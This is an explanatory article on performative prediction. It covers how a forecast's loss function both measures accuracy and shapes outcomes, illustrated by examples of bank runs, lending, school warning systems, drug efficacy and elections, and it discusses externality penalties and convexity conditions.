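# Choosing loss functions in performative prediction: accuracy and the side effects of predictions

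## What is performative prediction, and why does the loss function do two jobs?

Performative prediction is prediction in which publishing or using a forecast changes the data or outcomes it concerns. In the standard example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher repayments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) used this example, as a simplified illustration without field data, to introduce the framework that most later work has adopted. Predictions can be self-fulfilling in other settings too, as when a video platform expects a visitor to like a video and shows it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. They can also be self-defeating, as when a navigation service names one road as the fastest and drivers crowd onto it until it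 is slow.

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I apologise", which carry out an act instead of reporting one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, separates two effects in the lending case. First, the prediction can affect default through the interest rate, and the bank might deal with this by predicting default separately for each rate it could charge. Second, applicants may react to the model itself, for instance by changing their payment patterns to look like safer borrowers, so that the correlations in the bank's old records no longer hold. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this second effect harder to fix.

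### Loss, distribution map and risk

A predictive model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. It takes a person's features x (income, payment history) and returns a prediction ŷ of an outcome y (default or no default). One record z holds both x and y. Training requires a loss function, ℓ(z; θ), which measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the record z. A common choice is squared error, (ŷ − y)², which is zero when prediction and outcome match. A miss of 0.4 gives four times the loss of a miss of 0.2. Training means looking for the θ with the lowest average loss. The textbook theory assumes that the records come from a fixed distribution that does not depend on θ.

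Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption. In its place they put a distribution map, D(θ), the rule giving the distribution of data that results when someone deploys the model with parameters θ. The natural measure of a model's quality is then its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ).

This is the expected loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces. The parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution, and most of the subject's difficulties come from their appearance in the distribution. The bank seldom knows D beforehand. In the basic framework, the same model always produces the same distribution regardless of what came before it, a simplification that some later versions relax.

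With the distribution free to move, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produced, so that retraining leaves it unchanged:

θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θₛ).

("Argmin" means the value at which the expression is lowest.) A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce:

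θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ).

The bank can test for stability by refitting the model to the records it already has and checking whether anything changes. No such test exists for optimality, because data collected under one model generally provide no information about how a different model would perform once in use, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*.

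A biased coin shows how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. In Perdomo and colleagues' version, a feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the link between feature and outcome when nobody reacts to the prediction, and ε is the strength of the reaction. The model predicts ½ + θX, and the loss is squared error. If nobody reacts (ε = 0), the best choice is θ = μ. Otherwise the stable model has θₛ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance for people with X = +1, and the outcome is 1 for 75% of them. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the outcome is 1 for only 77%. The optimal model still has the lower performative risk, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction pushes outcomes away from even odds, where they are hardest to predict.

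### Can a public forecast be correct?

The stable coin model is correct about the world after people have reacted to it. Such a prediction is called a fixed point. If f(p) stands for the probabilities that hold after someone publishes the forecast p, then p is a fixed point when f(p) = p.

Long before machine learning, economists argued over whether a forecast can come true if publishing it changes the outcome. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, since an authoritative forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Majumdar, 1998) gives the example of a forecast that prices will rise sharply. People who believe it invest and produce more, supply grows, and the price rises by less than they expected. The forecaster can allow for this reaction,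 but people will react to the corrected forecast too, and so on without end. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on elections, showed that a forecast can still come true despite these reactions. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then its graph must meet the diagonal of the square somewhere between the left and right edges. At that point ŷ = R(ŷ), so the published forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

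The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster will reach it by correcting each error in turn. If R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, the forecast 0.5 is correct, but someone who starts at 0.2 and keeps changing the forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the theorem as a claim that such adjustments converge, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

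A more favourable recent result applies when predictions affect outcomes but not people's features. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated predictions efficiently. (Calibrated means that, among the cases given a 30% chance, the event occurs 30% of the time.) The proof requires outcomes to lie within a bounded range but does not require continuity. The answer to the 1928 question is therefore largely positive, but it is less useful than it may seem, because calibrated predictions can help make outcomes needlessly hard to predict. Perdomo constructed a case in which the predictions pass every test of calibration, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have a performative risk at least as high as that of any model in the comparison.

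The same gap appears when one pays forecasters for accuracy. The usual instrument is a proper scoring rule, a reward for probability forecasts that is highest in expectation for an honest report, if the report cannot affect the outcome. Write p for the list of probabilities that the forecaster reports, q for the probabilities that the forecaster believes, and S(p,q) for the score that the forecaster then expects. The rule is proper if S(q,q) ≥ S(p,q) for every p and q. A standard example is the quadratic score,

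S(p,q) = 2p·q − ||p||²,

where p·q multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ||p||² is the sum of the squares of p. An honest forecaster expects ||q||². Any other report loses exactly ||p − q||² against that, so honesty pays best. For a yes-or-no event the score comes to 1 − 2(ŷ − y)², which is squared error turned into a reward.

All of this assumes that q does not depend on the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when it does. In one example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the paper's response curve, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning that each would be exactly right if published. The quadratic score gives 0.52 for the 60% forecast and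 0.82 for each of the other two. The bank probably survives if the newspaper publishes 10% and probably fails if it publishes 90%. Depositors would prefer the first outcome, but a newspaper that cared only about its score would have no reason to.

### Forecasting and steering

A loss function thus has two effects. It determines how much each kind of error costs, which is what people normally have in mind when they choose one. In a performative setting it also determines which of the possible worlds counts as the better result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two with an identity. Let Risk(θ, D) be the expected loss of the model θ on data from the distribution D, and suppose that a model φ is in use and someone considers replacing it with θ. Then

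PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the brackets is the loss on today's data, and learning lowers it by fitting the model better. The difference in brackets is the change in loss caused by the data moving, and steering lowers it by moving the population to where the loss is smaller. The identity holds for any loss function, including squared error.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) contrasts two losses. Squared error, (ŷ − y)², is a loss for forecasting, which means matching the outcome that occurs. It is low when the prediction is close to the outcome, whether or not the outcome is good. The loss 1 − y, for an outcome that is either 0 or 1, is a loss for steering, which means changing which outcome occurs. It does not contain the prediction, so it is low when y = 1, however wrong the forecast was.

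The main example is the early warning systems that US school districts use to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating, so they can direct help to those at risk. Accuracy is an awkward standard for these systems because if one correctly identifies a pupil who would have dropped out, and the help works, the pupil graduates and the prediction looks wrong.

The choice of loss function can determine whether a pupil gets help, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that the system can predict only "will graduate" (ŷ = 1) or "will not" (ŷ = 0), and that the school helps the pupils it flags with ŷ = 0. One pupil graduates with probability 0.9 if helped and 0.6 if not. The expected squared error is 0.9 if the system flags this pupil and 0.4 if it does not, so a system trained on squared error does not flag the pupil, who then gets no help. Under the loss 1 − y, the expected losses are 0.1 and 0.4,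 so the system flags the pupil. Now suppose a classmate graduates with probability 0.99 if helped and 0.97 if not. A system trained on the loss 1 − y flags this pupil too, for a gain of two percentage points. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating even slightly, the system flags the whole school, and counsellors can no longer use the flags to decide whom to see first.

Most practical aims combine accuracy and steering. The district wants more pupils to graduate and predictions that its staff can rely on. It could add the two losses together, multiplying the steering loss by a weight λ that sets how much accuracy to give up for a given improvement in the side effect. In the example, any λ between about 1.7 and 48 flags the first pupil and leaves out the second. The range is that wide only because the two pupils differ so much. With a few hundred pupils in between, each change in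 λ would move somebody on or off the list.

Ordinary machine learning has little of this difficulty because, as Kim and Perdomo remark, most loss functions there serve the same purpose, accurate forecasting, and differ in how they penalise errors. Under performativity, minimising one loss can push outcomes towards 1 while minimising another pushes them towards 0. Someone who must fix the loss before training therefore has to choose between such goals in advance, which led Kim and Perdomo to look for "omnipredictors", single predictors that can be used for many losses after training.

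### Externalities and the design problem

The literature borrows the term "externality" from economics for an effect of a prediction on people or outcomes that a measure of accuracy does not count. Economists use the word more narrowly, for a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. If a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, an economist would not ordinarily call the harm an externality, because the borrower is a party to the loan and agreed to its price. It is an externality in the sense used here, because squared error measures only how accurately the bank predicted the default. The bank's own loss on the bad debt is one too. If the default lowers the value of the house next door, that effect is an externality in both senses. Externalities can also be beneficial,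 as when a warning leads a pupil to get help.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) wrote in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, in social settings, whoever chooses the loss function must balance predictive accuracy against the externalities that arise from the model's effect on the data. They named credit scoring and election forecasts as examples. A lender may want a model that predicts individual defaults accurately and also leads to a low average probability of default in the population. Miller and colleagues suggested adding a penalty on the resulting distribution to the loss as one way to pursue both goals. They raised the problem in the closing discussion of a mainly mathematical paper, and said that what to penalise depends on the social context.

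That choice is easier in some contexts than in others. Few people would object to fewer defaults, but a lender could also achieve them by rejecting every doubtful applicant, so the default rate cannot be the only thing that matters. The choice is harder for elections. Miller and colleagues sketch a model in which forecasting a large margin, in either direction, dissuades people from voting and so shifts the final margin. A forecaster who wanted to count that effect would have to specify whether they meant the effect on turnout, which many would be glad to see higher, or on the margin, which voters are supposed to decide for themselves.

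## Does training for accuracy alone leave the world as it was?

The obvious policy for a forecaster who wants to avoid taking sides is to train for accuracy alone. A lender that minimises squared error does not have to say how many defaults are too many, and an election forecaster does not need a view on turnout. Anyone who includes a side effect in the loss has to take a position on such matters and defend the weight they chose.

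Accuracy also makes forecasts easy to check. Readers can use a calibrated forecast without knowing the forecaster's motives. Oesterheld and colleagues defend fixed points for this reason. Readers can base decisions on a published probability if it is close to the probability that results from publishing it, but they can conclude nothing useful from it if the two may be far apart. Perdomo and colleagues see the same advantage in performatively stable models. A forecaster who adjusts a number for the public good loses this advantage, and outsiders who later find the number wrong cannot tell whether the forecaster meant well or made a mistake.

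Honest forecasts have these advantages, but a loss that measures only accuracy does not always reward honesty. It can also favour one outcome over another for reasons unrelated to their value to anyone.

### The newspaper and the bank

The newspaper that forecasts a bank run shows both problems. In the example by Oesterheld and colleagues, publishing the probability p leads to a run with probability

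f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A run is less likely than the newspaper forecasts when the forecast is between the fixed points at 10% and 60%, and more likely when it is between 60% and 90%, so 60% is a tipping point. If the newspaper kept changing its forecast to the probability that its previous forecast had produced, it would end up at 10% from any start below 60%, and at 90% from any start above.

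Suppose instead that the newspaper knows the curve and picks the forecast with the highest expected quadratic score. The curve and its fixed points come from Oesterheld and colleagues. The other figures here are calculated from their formula and do not appear in their paper.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run that follows | Expected score | Score minus 0.1 × probability of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
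| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0.810 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0.460 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0.730 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | 0.797 |

The correct forecasts of 10% and 90% tie, but the newspaper does better still by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is wrong by about five percentage points, and it makes a run almost inevitable. The best forecast at the safe end is about 3%, which is also wrong by about five points and scores 0.048 less. (Quadratic scoring is not peculiar in this respect: Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that only an honest report maximises when forecasts have no influence, some pattern of reactions makes an incorrect forecast score best.)

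Suppose we subtract λ times the probability of a run from the newspaper's score. Forecasting a run with certainty then scores 0.892 − 0.946λ, and the best low forecast scores about 0.844 − 0.082λ. The two scores are equal at λ ≈ 0.056, and above that value the newspaper's best forecast drops from 100% to about 3%. This lowers the probability of a run from 95% to 8% and the accuracy score by 0.048, on a scale from −1 to 1.

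Raising λ further barely reduces the probability of a run. At λ = 1 the best forecast is about 2.4% and a run still has a probability of about 8.2%, because no announcement can push it below 8.1%. The people choosing λ therefore need to agree only that avoiding a bank run is worth more than 0.056 of a score point, not on exactly how bad a run is. If the newspaper had to publish a fixed point, the two best fixed points would tie on accuracy, and any positive λ would favor the 10% forecast.

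Accuracy does not always favour disasters. If the tipping point moves from 60% to 40% and the other two fixed points stay where they are, the result reverses. The best-scoring forecast is then that a run is impossible, and under that forecast the probability of a run is 5.4%. Whether training for accuracy helps or harms depositors therefore depends on the position of the tipping point, which has no connection with how much a run would cost them.

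### Why accuracy favours predictable outcomes

The preference comes from a standard way of splitting up squared error. If an event happens with probability q after someone publishes the forecast p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecaster's mistake. The second is the variance of the outcome, which remains even if the forecast is exactly right. It is highest, at 0.25, when q is one half, and falls to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. The second term is also the variance for outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as incomes. An ordinary forecaster cannot change this variance, but a performative one can, and may accept a larger mistake in return for a less variable outcome. When the newspaper moves from 90% to 100%, its mistake adds 0.003 to the squared error, while the variance falls by 0.039.

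*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) works out how this trade affects forecasts and outcomes. It compares a forecaster who minimises performative risk with a naive one who repeats the last observed rate. In one of its cases, a company estimates how often its drug works, and patients who expect the drug to work do somewhat better because of the placebo effect. In the simplest version, the cure rate after the announcement is a weighted average of the announced rate and the rate that would have held without an announcement. The weight on the announced rate, α, measures how strongly belief affects the result.

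If a drug cures 70% of patients and α = 0.2, a naive forecaster announces 70%, which is exactly right and leaves the cure rate unchanged. Tsoy and colleagues' formula gives 76.7% as the forecast with the lowest squared error, and announcing it raises the cure rate to 71.3%. The squared error falls only from 0.210 to 0.207. If α is 0.4, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 100%, and 82% of patients recover.

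The higher cure rate is good for these patients, though Tsoy and colleagues point out that exaggerated estimates make it harder to find the best drug on the market. But the formula is symmetrical, so it can also make a poor drug worse. If a drug cures 30% of patients and α = 0.4, the forecaster minimizes error by announcing that the drug never works, which lowers the cure rate to 18%. A forecaster trained only for accuracy makes the good drug better and the poor drug worse because both changes move the cure rate away from one half.

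Whether training for accuracy changes the world therefore depends partly on how the forecaster pursues accuracy. In the drug example, the naive forecaster is accurate and has no side effect, but this does not hold for self-defeating predictions. Suppose that road A is the less busy of two roads on 70% of days, and that drivers avoid whichever road the forecast describes as busy. If the reaction is as strong as in the first drug example but in the opposite direction, the naive forecast of 70% lowers the share of such days to 62%. A forecaster who anticipates the reaction announces 61.4%, and the share falls only to 63.7%. In this case, the forecaster who anticipates the reaction is more accurate and has a smaller effect on the world.

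A smaller effect is not necessarily better. Tsoy and colleagues consider evenly used roads desirable, but the more accurate forecast evens out traffic less, because evenly spread traffic is the hardest to predict. They also studied forecasts that change faster than drivers can adapt. If drivers react strongly, the forecasts with the lowest long-run error swing from one extreme to the other, and traffic swings between the roads with them. The swings would seem chaotic to drivers, but a forecaster who knows the direction of the next one can predict it well.

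These results come from a model with yes-or-no outcomes and a linear reaction. Tsoy and colleagues offer the drug and traffic cases as interpretations, without field data. They expect the general tendency to hold in richer settings because the split between mistake and variance applies to many kinds of outcome. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) similarly concluded in *Performative Power* that firms can lower their error by steering people towards more predictable behaviour.

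One possible solution is to change what the forecaster predicts. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that risk assessments should predict counterfactual outcomes, such as what would happen to a patient who received no treatment. A forecaster cannot make that outcome easier to predict by changing who gets treated. The paper also cites earlier work in which optimising risk assessments for observable accuracy made outcomes worse. The proposal suits a hospital deciding whom to treat, provided that it has the data to estimate counterfactual outcomes. It is less useful to the newspaper's readers, who want to know whether the bank will fail now that everyone has read the forecast.

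### When every forecast comes true

In the bank example only three forecasts are exactly right, but Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which every model is right on average, so a model's expected squared error depends only on how variable the outcomes are. Each person has a positive feature x, and a model with parameter θ predicts θx. The outcome y then follows an exponential distribution with mean θx. Its standard deviation is also θx, so doubling θ doubles both.

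Whatever θ the forecaster chooses, the average outcome for a person with feature x is θx, exactly what the model predicts. Every θ is therefore performatively stable, but the models differ greatly in performative risk. The expected squared error for each person is the variance of their outcome, (θx)², which is lowest at θ = 0.

Miller and colleagues attach no particular meaning to y, but reading it as income makes the harm clear. Let x be years of training and θ the predicted income, in thousands of dollars, for each year of training. At θ = 3, people with ten years of training earn 30,000 dollars on average, and the forecast typically misses by about that much. At θ = 1, they earn 10,000 dollars on average, and the squared error is a ninth as large. At θ = 0, the model predicts that everybody will earn nothing, and everybody does earn nothing, so the forecast is perfect. Minimizing squared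 error therefore means choosing θ = 0, although a planner who cared about income would want θ as high as possible.

No actual forecast has this much power, and Miller and colleagues call the example a toy. Their realistic example is a pupil who hears that they are unlikely to do well in an exam, stops studying and gets a lower mark. The toy example also relies on the spread growing with the mean. If the spread were the same for every θ, every θ would give the same expected squared error.

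Training would also favour no prediction over another if the forecaster measured each error as a fraction of the prediction, because the average squared fraction is 1 for every positive θ. This is a problem for the claim that accuracy needs no value judgement. Squared error and percentage error are both reasonable measures of accuracy, and in ordinary prediction choosing between them is a technical decision about which mistakes matter more. In this example, training on squared error leads to poverty, while training on percentage error favours neither poverty nor wealth, so whoever picks the measure also decides, probably without noticing, whether training favours lower incomes.

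### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Someone who wants neutrality could respond by dropping the contest for the lowest error and asking only for calibration. The newspaper would then have no reason to announce a certain run, and, as Perdomo proved, forecasters can always meet this demand when people's features stay fixed. His condition is that

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c in a chosen collection. A test picks out some combination of features and forecasts, for example young applicants who received forecasts near 30%, and the condition requires the errors y − p within it to average out to almost nothing. Calibration that also holds within many groups of people goes by the name of multicalibration.

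In each round of the method, the forecaster publishes a prediction rule, a new case arrives, and the outcome follows, influenced by the forecast. The algorithm uses its past errors on similar cases and similar forecasts to choose the next forecast. If even forecasts near 1 have been too low, it predicts 1, and if even forecasts near 0 have been too high, it predicts 0. Otherwise, it predicts a value in between at which the past errors cancel. After n rounds, the finished predictor picks one of the n published rules at random for each new person. Its miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate for estimating an average from n observations.

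This works however people react, because algorithms of this kind keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each forecast before deciding the outcome, and the public's reaction can be no worse than that. Earlier methods for finding stable models required the reaction to be smooth. This excluded common arrangements, such as a school whose counsellors step in when a pupil's predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold.

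In ordinary prediction, this would be a strong guarantee. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that multicalibration over a rich enough class of groups implies a low loss, although calibration alone cannot distinguish an informative predictor from an uninformative one. Perdomo proved that only a weaker form of this implication holds when predictions are performative. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that passes the right tests is performatively stable but may still be far from performatively optimal.

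His counterexample has no features at all, only an event and a public forecast p. The event happens with probability

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

The event is thus one percentage point more likely than a low forecast and one point less likely than a high one. No single forecast is exactly right, since g(p) never equals p. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 50% or a number very slightly above it. The event has a 51% chance in the first case and a little over 49% in the second, so the two errors are equal and opposite. They nearly cancel in every test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, and the remainder shrinks as the two forecasts get closer.

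These forecasts keep the probability of the event near 50%, and since they hardly vary, they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their squared error is about 0.25, nearly the highest possible here. If a forecaster always said 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and the squared error would be 0.01.

Always saying 100% also gives a squared error of 0.01, and the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is an epidemic, the difference between these two forecasts matters greatly, but their squared error is the same. Choosing by calibration would rule out both, since each is off by one percentage point, and favor the 50% forecast, which leads to an epidemic half the time. More data or computing power would not help, because neither criterion takes into account whether epidemics are bad.

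Strong influence can also undermine the argument that accurate forecasts are easy to check. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies forecasts that give a set of outcomes which should contain the true one, say, 90% of the time. It examines whether a forecaster with limited data can guarantee this coverage at the performatively stable model. The answer depends on L, a limit on how far the distribution of the data can move for a given change in the model. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the coverage in every case without resorting to sets that include every possible outcome, such as "there will be a run or there will not".

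Their proof uses two worlds much like the two halves of Perdomo's example. In one, the event is always slightly more likely than the forecast, until it is nearly certain, and in the other it is always slightly less likely, until it is nearly impossible. The stable forecast is near 100% in the first world and near 0% in the second, yet any given forecast produces almost identical data in both. A forecaster with a limited sample therefore could not tell which way repeated corrections would lead. This does not contradict Perdomo's theorem, because a forecast of 50% would be very nearly calibrated in both worlds. If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², which is four times as much as without feedback when L is 0.5 and a hundred times as much when L is 0.9. These are worst-case figures, and a forecaster who knows more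 about how people react could need less data.

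## How can a side effect be written into the loss?

Neither a low error nor calibration depends on whether an outcome is good or bad, so a forecaster who cares about the difference has to add it to the objective. The most direct way is an externality penalty, a term added to the loss that depends on the resulting data and not on the prediction error. Miller and colleagues suggested choosing the θ that minimises

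E[ℓ(z; θ) + (z − z*)ᵀQ(z − z*)], where z ~ D(θ).

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, z is a list of numbers that records one member of the population after people have reacted to the model, z* lists the target values for those numbers, and Q is a square matrix of weights. If each record gives the average loan size and default rate of one bank branch, and loan size doesn't matter, Q has a single non-zero entry, which multiplies the squared distance between the default rate and its target. Entries off the diagonal apply to pairs of numbers and can, for instance, increase the penalty when loan size and default rate both exceed their targets. Q must be positive semidefinite, which means the penalty is never negative.

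The penalty is symmetric, so it applies to a branch with too few defaults as well as one with too many. A regulator may want this if the branch has so few defaults because it turned away every doubtful applicant.

No data set contains z* or Q. The bank's managers or its regulator could probably name a target default rate. To choose Q, they must also decide how much prediction error they would accept to bring defaults closer to that target, and they cannot learn this from past loan records.

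### What the weight buys

An invented lending example shows how the terms interact. A lender predicts the default rate θ of a portfolio and sets interest rates to match, so a higher prediction leads to more defaults. The default rate that follows is

z = 0.1 + 0.5θ + noise.

If the lender predicted no risk at all, 10% of borrowers would default, and each percentage point on the prediction adds half a point. The target is 10%, and the lender minimises the expected value of

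½(z − θ)² + (λ/2)(z − 0.1)².

Here λ/2 takes the place of Q. The noise has the same spread whatever the lender predicts, so it does not affect the choice of θ. The remaining loss is ½(0.1 − 0.5θ)² + (λ/2)(0.5θ)², which is lowest at θ = 0.2/(1 + λ).

| Weight λ | Forecast | Default rate that follows | Forecast error | Excess over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |
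| ⅓ | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 3 | 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 9 | 2% | 11% | 9 points | 1 point |

In every row the last two columns add up to ten points. The lender pays for each point off the default rate with one point of forecast error, and λ, an exchange rate between the two, settles how many points to buy. The best forecast is always the one whose error is λ times the excess. Moving from a 20% forecast to a 10% one adds 25 squared points of error and removes 75 squared points of excess. Moving on to 5% adds another 31 and removes only 19, which is worthwhile at λ = 3 but not at λ = 1. (Whether a lender may announce 10% while expecting 15% is a separate question, about honesty.)

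The weight λ sets how much error the lender will accept to lower the default rate by a point, but how much error that takes depends on how borrowers react to the forecast. If each point added to the forecast raised the default rate by 0.3 points instead of 0.5, cutting the forecast by one point would lower the default rate by 0.3 points and add 0.7 points of error. Each point off the default rate would then add 2.3 points of error. At λ = 1, the lender would forecast 12.1% and see 13.6% default, only slightly below the 14.3% that results from optimizing accuracy alone. A lender who doesn't know how borrowers react therefore can't tell how much a given λ will lower defaults.

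The target matters as much as the weight. With a target of 5% and λ = 1, the best forecast is 5% and the default rate is 12.5%, the same as with a target of 10% and λ = 3. No forecast can reach the 5% target, since 10% of borrowers default even when the lender predicts no risk, but the target still lowers the best forecast. A committee that debates λ but leaves the target to a technical team has therefore made only part of the decision.

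In the lending example, a single number determines both accuracy and improvement, so every improvement reduces accuracy. A model with many parameters has more room to improve outcomes without losing accuracy. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict wine quality from 13 measurements. They assumed that producers would change their wine in whichever direction the model associated with higher quality. Their λ likewise sets the importance of improvement relative to accuracy. When producers could change only some of the measurements, a model trained for accuracy led to better wine in about 40% of cases. Raising λ brought this to 100% with little or no loss of accuracy, because models that fit the data about equally well can lead producers to make very different changes. The result comes from a simulation that used a more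 flexible model, fitted to all the data, in place of the true relationship between the measurements and quality. Rosenfeld and colleagues also measured accuracy on the original wines, before producers changed them, so their trade-off leaves out part of what performative risk includes. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) computes a similar trade-off curve between accuracy and social welfare.

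### When the best model is easy to find

The lender can find the best forecast by hand because the graph of its objective is a single bowl. With thousands of parameters, a computer has to search by moving downhill in small steps, and it is guaranteed to reach the lowest point only if the objective is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. The error of the newspaper that forecasts a bank run is not convex. It has two valleys, and a search that moves downhill in small steps cannot cross from one to the other.

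Performative risk can fail to be convex even when the loss is convex on every fixed data set, because changing θ also moves the data. Miller and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. It uses three numbers:

- γ is the least upward curvature of the loss in θ when the data stay fixed.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss in θ can change as the data change.
- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in θ. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one into the other.

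For half the squared error, γ and β are both 1. In the lending example, ε is 0.5 because a one-point change in the forecast changes the default rate by half a point.

The condition also requires what Miller and colleagues call mixture dominance. For any fixed model, the loss on data produced by a model halfway between θ and θ′ must be no higher than the average of its losses on data produced by θ and by θ′, and likewise for other proportions. In the lending example, forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to default rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. An equal mixture of the 15% and 25% outcomes has the same average as the 20% outcome but is more spread out, which makes squared error higher, so the requirement holds. It also holds for any loss when the outcome is yes or no and its probability is linear in θ.

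Under mixture dominance, the curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − 2εβ, so the risk is convex whenever ε ≤ γ/(2β). This threshold cannot be relaxed in general. For example, suppose the data point is always z = εθ and the loss is (γ/2)θ² − βθz. The loss is convex in θ for any fixed z, but substituting εθ for z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ², which is concave when ε > γ/(2β).

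The lending example lies exactly on the threshold, since 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the theorem guarantees only that the risk does not curve downwards, although its actual curvature is 0.25. Miller and colleagues prove a stronger result for location families, in which the model shifts the data by an amount linear in its parameters. For a single parameter and half the squared error, the bound becomes 1 − 2ε + ε², or (1 − ε)², which gives the correct 0.25 here. It is never negative, however strongly borrowers react, because the lender's error, apart from noise, is 0.1 − (1 − ε)θ, which is linear in θ, and the square of a linear function never curves downwards. This stronger result also covers models that stretch the data in proportion to their parameters.

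The election forecast works in the same way. Miller and colleagues write the final margin as y = g(x) + μᵀθ + noise, where x holds information such as past polls, g is any function of it, and μ describes how the forecasting model shifts the vote. The model predicts xᵀθ. The error y − xᵀθ is again linear in θ, so both its square and its absolute value are convex for any g and any μ. The formula is only a rough description of an election, because it shifts every contest by the same amount, whatever its polls. But a shift proportional to each contest's own forecast would also be linear in θ, so both losses would still be convex. A forecaster who worried about turnout could penalize lost votes instead. If turnout falls in proportion to the size of the forecast margin, the penalty is a multiple of |xᵀθ|, which is V-shaped and therefore convex.

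A designer can add any convex function f(z) to the loss of a location family, and the added term's average will be convex in θ. The data in such a family are z = z₀ + μθ, where z₀ is what the record would have been without the model's influence. For each z₀, f(z₀ + μθ) is a convex function of θ, and an average of convex functions is convex. In the lending example, the penalty raises the curvature from 0.25 to 0.25(1 + λ), so a larger λ makes the minimum sharper. The penalty has this effect only when the search for θ takes the borrowers' reaction into account. It has no effect on ordinary retraining, because θ does not appear in f(z).

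The guarantee depends on a linear reaction. The newspaper's readers react nonlinearly, so its best forecast jumps from one local minimum of the loss to the other as λ rises, whereas the lender's best forecast decreases smoothly.

### Penalties on the model instead of the data

Some penalties in this literature look similar but apply to the model's errors or parameters. They serve other purposes, and the guarantee for f(z) does not cover them.

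Fairness penalties are one example. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines a common one, which penalizes the variance of the loss between groups. In the paper's example, half of the people have x = 1 and y = −1, the other half have x = 2 and y = 1, and the model predicts θx. Both groups have a squared error of 1 at θ = 0 and 9 at θ = 2, so the penalty is zero at both points, but it rises to a peak between them. With a weight of 0.6, the penalty's downward curvature around θ = 1 outweighs the upward curvature of the ordinary loss, and the objective is no longer convex.

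Jin and colleagues replace the variance with the average of the squared group losses. This penalty is convex and still gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, but it also penalizes losses that are high but equal. Unlike an externality penalty, it contains θ, so retraining takes it into account. Their guarantee that retraining converges requires weaker reactions to predictions as the penalty's weight increases. In simulations that combined real credit records with assumed reactions, the new penalties narrowed the gap in losses between two age groups.

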